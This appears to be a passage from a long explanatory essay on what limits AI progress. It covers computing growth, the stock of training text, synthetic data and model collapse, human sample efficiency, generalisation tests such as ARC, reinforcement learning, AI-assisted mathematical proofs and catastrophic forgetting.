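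A reader of the essay objected that it ignored analogue chips, which compute with continuously varying electrical quantities and can do so where the data are stored. Such chips would avoid much of the data movement, but they have not yet delivered the promised advantage of several orders of magnitude.

The first year's evidence favours Fu. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on moving data, so this is progress on the bottleneck that Dettmers emphasises. Physical limits also leave room for further gains in energy efficiency. At the usual 28 per cent a year, the 200-fold gain that Ho and colleagues thought possible would take more than 20 years.

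Dettmers's argument about the growth of resources is stronger. Most of the fourfold annual increase in training computation came from buying more chips and running them for longer, which nobody can do indefinitely. Under the 2022 formula, a hundredfold increase in computation is enough to halve the reducible loss. At fourfold growth a year, that increase takes a little over three years. If budgets stopped growing and the computation a dollar buys rose by 28 per cent a year, it would take about 19. Further progress would then depend mainly on getting more out of each operation, as Anthropic did in 2026.

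## Data: how much is left and how much a learner needs

More computation improves pretraining only if there is enough text to train on. By the 2022 formula, a hundred times the computation requires about ten times the text, and the internet grows much more slowly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three ways data can fall short. A developer lacks quantity if it needs more of what it already has, such as encyclopaedia articles. It lacks quality if its examples show a skill at a mediocre level, and coverage if they don't show the skill at all. Downloading more web pages can increase quantity, but it does little for coverage when nobody has written the missing knowledge down.

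### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text written by people exists. They started from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly

2.5 × 10¹¹ × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues allow for the uncertainty in each number and reach a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then make two corrections that nearly cancel out. Only 10 to 40 per cent of the text is good enough to train on, but a model can usefully be trained on good text several times, which they count as multiplying it three- to fivefold. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

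The largest training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens about three and a half years later. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers would use up the stock of available text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

The leading companies no longer publish the size of their training sets, so it is hard to tell how close developers are to running out of data. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025, trained on 40 trillion tokens, in line with the trend in training set size. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum essay, also gives 40 trillion as the upper end for open models in 2026, but the trend would have reached 86 trillion by then.

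Most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A run of that size needs only about 18 trillion tokens at the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. But according to Patel and Han (2026), writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, some leading models exceed that ratio by up to a hundred times. At a hundred times the ratio, a run with the same compute would need 180 trillion tokens. One model could therefore have used anything from 6 to 60 per cent of the effective stock.

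In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that pretraining would end because "we have but one internet". *Synthetic data powering pretraining*, a 2026 lecture, contrasts this with a statement eleven months later by Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models. Vinyals reported a drastic improvement from one Gemini generation to the next and "no walls in sight". The falling pretraining losses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 fit Vinyals's view better, though neither company has disclosed how much of the drop came from more text.

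### Better text or better models

Developers can also get more out of the text they have. Better text lets a model reach a given performance with less computation, though researchers usually attribute such gains to algorithms. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data explains most of the gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers this possible, but also suggests that a handful of innovations that work better at large scale may explain much of them.

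Patel and Han tried to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages from across the web that a trained classifier picked out as useful. Patel and Han trained models from scratch on combinations of recipe and text, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. They worked out how much computation each combination needed to reach the same score.

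At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data raised efficiency 12-fold, and six years of better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Both improvements together raised it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied. Better recipes therefore added little to what better data had already achieved, at least on these tests.

Their largest runs used four million times less computation than Llama 3.1, and there are good reasons to expect a different balance at full scale. Much research on models has gone into making enormous runs possible, for example by keeping training stable and saving memory, and small experiments can't measure those benefits. Small networks also benefit more from careful filtering, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. Ho and colleagues earlier used larger models to estimate a total gain of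 about threefold a year, though with very wide uncertainty. Patel and Han add that tests of programming or problem-solving might favour quite different ways of choosing text.

Most of the collections were selected from the same crawl of the web, so the gains came from picking better parts of a fixed stock. Even if the result holds for large models, developers cannot keep making gains this way indefinitely. Synthetic data, meaning training data produced by AI models or simulations, could enlarge the stock, but Patel and Han did not test it.

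### Training on a model's own output

The best-known warning about synthetic data comes from Shumailov, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They found that training indiscriminately on earlier models' output causes lasting defects, because rare kinds of content disappear. They called this "model collapse" and observed it in language models and simpler generative models.

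Sampling alone can cause rare material to disappear when models are trained on the output of earlier models. Suppose that one document in a thousand is in a rare dialect, and that a model has learnt this proportion perfectly. If it writes 1,000 documents to train its successor, the chance that none of them is in the dialect is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A successor that copies only what it has seen will then never use the dialect, and nor will any later model. If the dialect survives, its share changes at random in each generation and will probably reach zero eventually. Real networks also make errors that add to the loss.

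Keeping the original documents largely prevents this. Let p be the dialect's share and n the number of documents in each generation. If new documents replace the old ones, each generation adds a sampling error with a variance of about p(1 − p)/n, and these variances pile up. If batch t instead joins a pool with all the earlier batches, it makes up only 1/t of the pool, so its error adds only 1/t² as much variance. However many generations follow, the total stays below

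(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) × p(1 − p)/n ≈ 1.64 × p(1 − p)/n.

In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound with the same factor for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a formula to data. They also found that small language models avoided collapse when synthetic text was added to the original text instead of replacing it. Adding is more realistic than replacing, because developers can keep their old copies of the web. They will need those copies, because AI wrote slightly more than half of new online articles by early 2025, according to an analysis by the firm Graphite cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

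A model that avoids collapse has not necessarily improved, because its own unfiltered output tells it nothing new about the world. A checker can add what is missing. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI can produce a large supply of mathematics problems and keep only those whose answers check out. Suppose a model solves a share q of the problems, and the checker accepts every correct solution and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is

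q / (q + (1 − q)f).

If the model solves a problem one time in five (q = 0.2) and the checker accepts 1 per cent of wrong solutions (f = 0.01), 96 per cent of the accepted solutions are correct. By training on them, the model can learn to solve reliably what it used to solve one time in five. If the checker accepts 25 per cent of wrong solutions (f = 0.25), only half the accepted solutions are correct. That may be realistic for some software tasks. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept. If the model never solves a problem, the checker has no correct solutions to select.

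Even without a checker, extra computation can get more out of a fixed body of text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* collects several examples. Training four times on the same text lowers the loss almost as much as training once on four times as much new text. A method from 2025, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, finds pairs of related documents, trains a model to write one from the other, and adds its output to the training set. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters gained up to 60 per cent of the improvement that twenty times as much real text would have brought. In a 2026 experiment, Lee and colleagues first trained a network on about 160 million tokens of non-language data, made up of patterns that random rules had produced on a grid. The network then learnt ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation, and the patterns worked better as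 preparation than ten times as many tokens of web text.

Nobody has shown that such methods can replace human text in the largest models. Stanford HAI reports that mixing real and synthetic text sometimes speeds up training five- to tenfold, but that the resulting models are no better than those trained on real text. Training on purely synthetic text has worked mainly for small models and narrow tasks. The newsletter *Generating persistent, editable 3D worlds* describes a model with 321 million parameters that performed best in its size class after training on fewer than 200 billion synthetic tokens. Those tokens were derived from Wikipedia, so the model still depended on human writing.

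### How much less people need

A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, or 125 million tokens at 0.8 words per token. Llama 4 Scout trained on 320,000 times as many. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person encounters about 200 million tokens by adulthood, and he puts the gap between people and leading models at close to a millionfold.

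Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information per second. That adds up to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 200 million waking seconds before age 12. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens receives about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, at 4 bits per token, so by this measure the child has received 15 times as much information.

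However, people born blind grow up to be just as intelligent, as both Patel and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes point out. Byrnes thinks vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the data from the senses. If people can do without nearly all of that data, its volume can't be the reason they need so few words.

The word count also leaves out evolution, which may have given people useful starting assumptions. The genome is much too small to contain a trained network, since its three billion letters carry at most 6 billion bits and a brain has about 150 trillion synapses, but it could still hold some of these assumptions. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise things such as ladders and monsters. The time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Disguising objects in a similar game hardly affected a learning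 program, which had never relied on recognising them. The players' assumptions clearly saved them a lot of practice, although the experiment can't show how many came from their genes and how many from childhood.

Patel objects that none of this explains why models still need so much data after pretraining. An experienced programmer can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers. Developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes to teach a model a new professional skill, and the model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. But *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that a leading model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example in its input. Models can therefore learn quickly when a task builds on what they already represent well.

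Size might explain part of the difference, because larger networks need less text to reach the same loss. By the 2022 formula the effect is limited. Chinchilla's reducible loss was 0.247, of which the data term made up 0.163. An infinitely large network would lose only the other term, so it could match Chinchilla with

(0.247 / 0.163)^(1/0.28) ≈ 4.4

times less text. Patel puts the saving at about tenfold for a model with the best balance of parameters and text. Either factor is tiny beside 320,000, so if people and models differ mainly in how they learn, enlarging today's models will not close the gap. The formula describes one way of training, though, and a different learning method could have a different curve.

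Some methods already need much less real experience. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a video game and practises inside it. After about two hours of real play per game, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games, but did very badly on some that need long exploration. Byrnes argues that simulated practice still counts when we compare machines with brains. If AlphaZero had played 100 real games of chess and 40 million simulated ones, the 40 million would still matter. This is a fair point about how brains differ from machines, but a developer with plenty of computation and too little real data needs a way to replace data with computation, and simulated practice provides one.

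The comparison with people shows that a learner can need far less text than today's models use. *But won't we run out of data*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that a shortage would delay developers only until somebody invents more efficient methods. We can't infer from the existence of brains how long that would take. Developers can also tolerate some inefficiency in training, because they pay for it once and can then run any number of copies. They can't tolerate it everywhere, because a superintelligence must also outperform people at unfamiliar tasks for which nobody has prepared millions of examples.

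### A delay or a lasting brake

Forethought considers what would happen if AI systems matched human AI researchers and went on improving AI software inside a data centre. It does not expect a shortage of data to stop them, because better software needs less computation and less data to reach the same ability, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

Forethought expects data quality to be a bigger problem than quantity. Developers now filter the web and pay experts to demonstrate their skills, which brings training data up to the level of the best people. There are no human demonstrations above that level to collect, so AI systems would have to produce them, for instance by thinking for a long time about each example.

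AI systems that invent new methods would also face what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs written by people. If an AI system invented a replacement, there would be only a few papers about it, and a learner that needs many examples would get little from them. The system might therefore be worse at research with its own invention than with the transformer. To catch up, it would have to generate a large and varied set of examples or find a way to learn from fewer.

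Forethought argues that data problems would slow each improvement, but that each would still take less time than the one before. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Forethought thinks data problems are unlikely to more than double the total time.

This works only if the handicap stays about the same. If it doubled at each step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6 times the duration the step would otherwise have, every step would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought has a good reason to expect that the paradigm tax won't grow this way, because a system that can learn a new method from a few examples is no longer subject to it. The case is weaker for data quality. Forethought points out that data in many areas have already approached the level of top experts, and that the effect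 is probably small if progress in those areas has not slowed, but it has no measurement of this.

Reed thinks the main problem is that the data cover too few tasks. People have published plenty of advice on how to run a company or conduct a negotiation, but hardly any complete records of people doing these things. Programming is unusual because the text is the work itself. For most tasks, Reed argues, the data do not exist, so even a very efficient learner would have nothing to learn from. Simulations would not help much, because simulated customers have only the preferences that the simulator's designers assume, and people reveal their real preferences only by making choices. Reed therefore expects general superintelligence to require slow, expensive use of AI throughout the economy.

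Forethought agrees that AI companies would need data from real workplaces but thinks they could collect it quickly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Many firms might refuse to share such records, though Forethought expects competition to make them more willing. Reed, however, told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, the first attempt to train on the recordings would fail, and such delays could add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that there are already too few human experts for this work.

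Reed's point about missing data applies to people as well. A new manager has no record of next year's negotiations and learns by taking part in them. An AI system that learnt as efficiently as a person could do the same, so the lack of records would hold it back no more than it does people. Its copies could also work in thousands of firms at once. The lack of records would be a much more serious obstacle for a system that needs thousands of attempts at each task.

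The outcome therefore depends largely on whether AI researchers could find an efficient learning algorithm without first collecting data from every kind of work. Forethought is optimistic because learning algorithms transfer between subjects much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learnt both games. Reed answers that researchers can't tell which learning algorithm is best without testing the candidates on a varied set of real problems, though he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. According to Transformer, one side expects AI to start transforming the world within months of automating its own research, while the other expects the necessary advances to take perhaps five years, perhaps 20 or more.

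## Generalisation: new situations and new concepts

Even a learner that needs little data will eventually meet something its data did not contain. Some things are much newer than others, so it is imprecise to say, as critics often do, that AI systems fail at anything new. For a model that has seen millions of sums, 48,213 + 7,985 is a new case of a familiar kind. A puzzle that requires familiar steps in an untried order is a new combination of known parts. Negative numbers were a new concept to people who had only counted things.

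There is no sharp line between a new combination of old concepts and a new concept, because people can define any new concept in terms of older ones. A negative number, for example, is the answer to a subtraction such as 3 − 5. One rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the new notion deserves a name. Naming a combination that is useful only once saves nothing, but a definition that takes 500 bits to write down and shortens each of 20 proofs by 100 bits saves mathematicians 1,500 bits overall.

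### New cases and longer cases

According to learning theory, trained models should succeed on new cases from the same distribution as the training examples. Testers first have to make sure their cases are new, which is hard when models train on much of the internet. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment in which Deng and colleagues hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked commercial models to guess them. Some models guessed correctly, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. But models also predict text that cannot have been in their training data, such as the news articles in Greene's compression tests.

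Larger cases of a familiar problem can be harder for a model than new cases of the same size. Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and every model's accuracy fell to zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy reached zero, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

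Critics attacked the study's design. Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of its river-crossing puzzles have no solution, so the models could only fail them. He also found that models could write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, whereas the study had asked them to list all 32,767 moves. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated the experiments. Once they left out the impossible river crossings, models solved very large ones. But the models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves, so a lack of space to write out the moves can't explain that failure.

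Small errors might explain why accuracy collapses on longer versions of the Tower of Hanoi, even if the model understands the puzzle. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time completes 31 moves without a mistake in 73 per cent of attempts, 255 moves in 8 per cent, and 1,023 moves in 0.003 per cent. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to solve the 20-disk version, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They asked the model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several of its answers. People had supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so the result does not show that a model could have organised it alone.

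Another of the Apple results is more relevant to novelty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web contains few worked examples of river crossings that large.

### The ARC tests

François Chollet designed the first ARC test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns a new rule from a few examples. Each task shows several pairs of coloured grids and has its own hidden rule, which turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill each enclosed shape with the colour of the nearest dot. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid.

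The tasks are novel mostly in how they combine familiar ideas, such as symmetry, counting and containment. Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed for the evaluation tasks also appears in the training tasks. The title refers to a small network he trained from scratch on the tasks alone.

The best score on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, rose from 20 per cent in 2019 to only 34 per cent when the foundation ARC Prize launched its competition in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90 per cent in December 2025. Ordinary people averaged 64 per cent on the public evaluation tasks in a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues.

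ARC-AGI-2 has harder combinations. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize told the AI Engineer World's Fair that his team had tested over 400 people in person and kept only tasks that people could solve, though not every participant solved every task. The winner of the 2025 competition reached 24 per cent at $0.20 per task. Among commercial systems, ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per task, and 54 per cent for a more elaborate system at $30. A year later, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a winning score of 91.25 per cent, with three other teams above 85. The competition systems had to run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard using four data-centre chips for twelve hours. Several agents wrote and tested small programs, each expressing a guess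 at a task's rule.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions or stated goals. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. Players are scored on how many actions they need on each level compared with a human baseline, so trying everything earns little. The baseline was originally the second-best person's result on each level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this depended too much on luck, so ARC Prize switched to a baseline that reflects more typical play. Scores from before and after the switch are therefore not strictly comparable.

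In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the best verified score is 0.51 per cent at launch and 7.78 per cent in July. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* described the most common failure in the spring, which was that models noticed correct details but did not fit them into a picture of the whole game. By autumn the scores were very different:

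| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's own memory system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The developers' systems also preserve its hidden reasoning. The standard set-up is better for comparing models with one another, but the developers' systems seem to give a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their thoughts after every move.

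According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. In these games, at least, it learnt from less experience than people need. But it was much more expensive. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, which would have paid for more than a thousand human attempts, since people received about $13 per game attempted and another $5 if they completed it.

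People can make up for some of what a model lacks by changing how they use it. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13 to 95 per cent without changing its parameters. Their software made the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything it had seen, and plan its moves inside the program. They reran low-scoring games on a stronger setting and kept the better result, which inflates the figure, but most of the improvement must come from the procedure. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for game rules. When testers let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and added programs for combat and moving guards as it met them.

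These results contradict the claim that language models can handle only what they have memorised, but they don't show that models can handle any new combination. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that the reasoning of leading systems still depends on how well their training covers the subject, and describes a subtle kind of contamination. A Gemini model that received the grids only as numbers referred to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, without having been told about them. Keeping the test tasks secret does not prevent a developer from training on thousands of similar puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard success at them as proof of human-level AI. It plans to release a fourth version in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

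### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Much of the improvement in reasoning since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. If it only made them more reliable, pretraining on human text would still limit what a model can do.

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

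pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the correct ones, c, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but with enough attempts, often a few hundred at most, the base models overtook them. This could happen if, for example, a base model solved each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, while the trained model solved one of them 90 per cent of the time and never solved the other. With one attempt, the trained model would average 45 per cent and the base model 10. With 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model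 would solve only one. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning they studied narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions widened that range.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in the same year with a method they called ProRL. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on 136,000 problems that included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed in all of its attempts, and it improved most where the original had been weakest. However, the original had already learnt from a stronger model's worked solutions, so it wasn't strictly a base model.

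A correct final answer can also be a lucky guess, which helps base models when k is large. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the reasoning was right too, and on that measure the trained models stayed ahead at every k tested.

Later experiments used artificial tasks to control what the model already knew. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations then enabled it to combine more than two. Training it on its own correct solutions to the same problems did not. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue found in December 2025 that reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve when the training problems were difficult but not out of reach, and when pretraining had included at least a little of the relevant material. Both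 results suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in new ways, but that the model must already have some grasp of those skills.

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "ability". A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually write any proof. If reinforcement learning raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a billion to one in two, the base model had the ability only in a sense that is useless in practice.

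### The abstraction barrier

A model that combines known concepts very well might still be unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues discuss this possibility as the "abstraction barrier", an idea from their colleague Alexander Lerchner. The text that models learn from describes the world in concepts that people have already worked out. A thought experiment illustrates the barrier with a model trained only on science from before Isaac Newton, including Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's work on falling bodies. The question is whether the model could arrive at the idea that one force explains both.

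Newton defined his concepts in existing words and mathematics, and a model can produce any sequence of words. Any barrier to inventing new concepts would therefore have to lie in finding the right definition among countless useless ones and recognising its value.

Demis Hassabis has proposed a real version of the test, in which a model that knows nothing later than 1911 has to discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In December 2025, Daniel Göttlich, Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained only on old texts, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. They built the models to study how people of those periods thought, not to make discoveries. Each has 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 80 billion tokens, about one five-hundredth as many as Llama 4 Scout. If such a model failed to discover relativity, its small size could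 be the reason. A success would be convincing only if no later text had got into its training data, for instance through a modern editor's footnotes.

Experiments with planetary orbits avoid both problems because researchers can generate all the data they need. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the paths accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. They found a meaningless formula instead of Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had learnt to predict orbits without forming a concept of gravity.

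Ziming Liu and colleagues showed in 2026 that this outcome depends on the design of the network. A transformer that could use a long stretch of past positions fitted ellipses to the orbits, much as Kepler had. When limited to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit whole curves, and quantities corresponding to Newton's forces appeared inside it. Transformers can therefore form such a concept, but good prediction alone did not lead them to it. Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's answer when they chose the restriction. A machine that goes beyond human science would have to find the helpful restriction without knowing the answer.

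### Three mathematical discoveries

AI's mathematical results from 2026 test the barrier better, because nobody knew the answers in advance. Three of them differ in how new their methods were and how much humans contributed.

Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. In symbols, it is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. The best arrangements known were based on square grids. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. It replaced the whole numbers behind the grid with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, some of which mathematicians had studied since the 1960s for unrelated reasons. The model connected a problem and a theory that people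 had already supplied. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In July the developers of the proof checker Lean recorded a 1.2-million-line formal version, which people had helped to produce.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first, so two inputs never give the same output. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs with the same output. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*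 (2026) that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. The search therefore needed some insight, but the result is a set of formulas written in existing mathematical language. It would be a new concept only if mathematicians extracted a general principle from it.

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It states that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all have real part ½. A zero with real part β makes the count of primes up to x differ from its expected value by roughly x^β. When x is a trillion, x^0.5 is a million and x^0.6 is about 16 million, so even a single zero with real part 0.6 would eventually produce much larger deviations. AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis by October, and human experts have analysed that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis.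 What Happens Now?* (2026).

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The hard part shows that there are arbitrarily late ranges of x throughout which certain weighted sums over primes never exceed about x^½. A zero with real part above ½ would eventually push one of these sums over that limit, so no such zero exists. Finally, the zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of ½, so there are none below ½ either.

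*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who contributed what. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and they guided the search for a similar situation in the real problem. The model for the proof was Stepanov's method for an analogous hypothesis about curves. That method counts how many times over a function is zero at a point, a notion with no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge's ideas led the two to try imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested the chain's surprising length, about √X for primes up to X, or a million lifts when X is a trillion. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

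Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that AI could not have done this alone and that a brilliant mathematician guided it for months. Alpöge's contribution was clearly important, but nobody has shown that it was indispensable, and OpenAI's model needed no such guide for the unit distance problem. Earlier results had also raised the worry that AI might be solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch. A week before the announcement, forecasters did not expect a solution until 2035.

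The three results refute one version of the barrier, that models can only repeat combinations people have already made. Whether models can form concepts that reorganise a field is still open. The best candidate for such a concept is the long chains of theta lifts, which play the role of a notion that was missing for whole numbers, although they came from Alpöge and Claude together. If other mathematicians start using the chains and write shorter proofs, the chains will deserve a name of their own. Lean cannot show whether the ideas are fruitful, because it only checks that a proof is correct. For now the proof is about 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), and Marcus points out that nobody has drawn general lessons from it.

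### Fields without exact checking

AI models may achieve less in other fields than their success in mathematics suggests, even if their skill carries over completely. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject failed attempts, so a model needs only one success among many. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a hard problem in a field without a checker, and one in a thousand succeeds. It would produce about ten good proposals, but nobody would have a quick way to find them among the rest.

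The skill itself may not carry over completely either. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI ability. One of the two, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. But a computer can check whether a player has completed an ARC-AGI-3 level, so that score can't show whether skills transfer to work that has no exact check.

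Observation can test new concepts in the natural sciences, but it can be very slow. Newton published his laws in 1687, and one of their most famous confirmations came in 1758, when Halley's comet returned as Edmond Halley had predicted from them. A machine could test a new concept faster where old records contain the evidence, or where an experiment takes hours instead of decades.

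## Learning algorithms: continual learning, memory and long tasks

A mathematician who works on a problem for a year is better prepared for the next one, but a language model that does the same usually ends the year with the parameters it started with, because developers stop changing them when training ends. Many researchers think a superintelligence would need continual learning, which is the ability to learn from experience after training and retain what it learns without losing earlier skills. They disagree about whether developers can add this ability to current models or will have to replace them.

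### Why networks forget

Training a neural network on something new tends to erase what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They taught a small network sums that involve adding one, then sums that involve adding two, and as it learned the second set it lost the ability to do the first.

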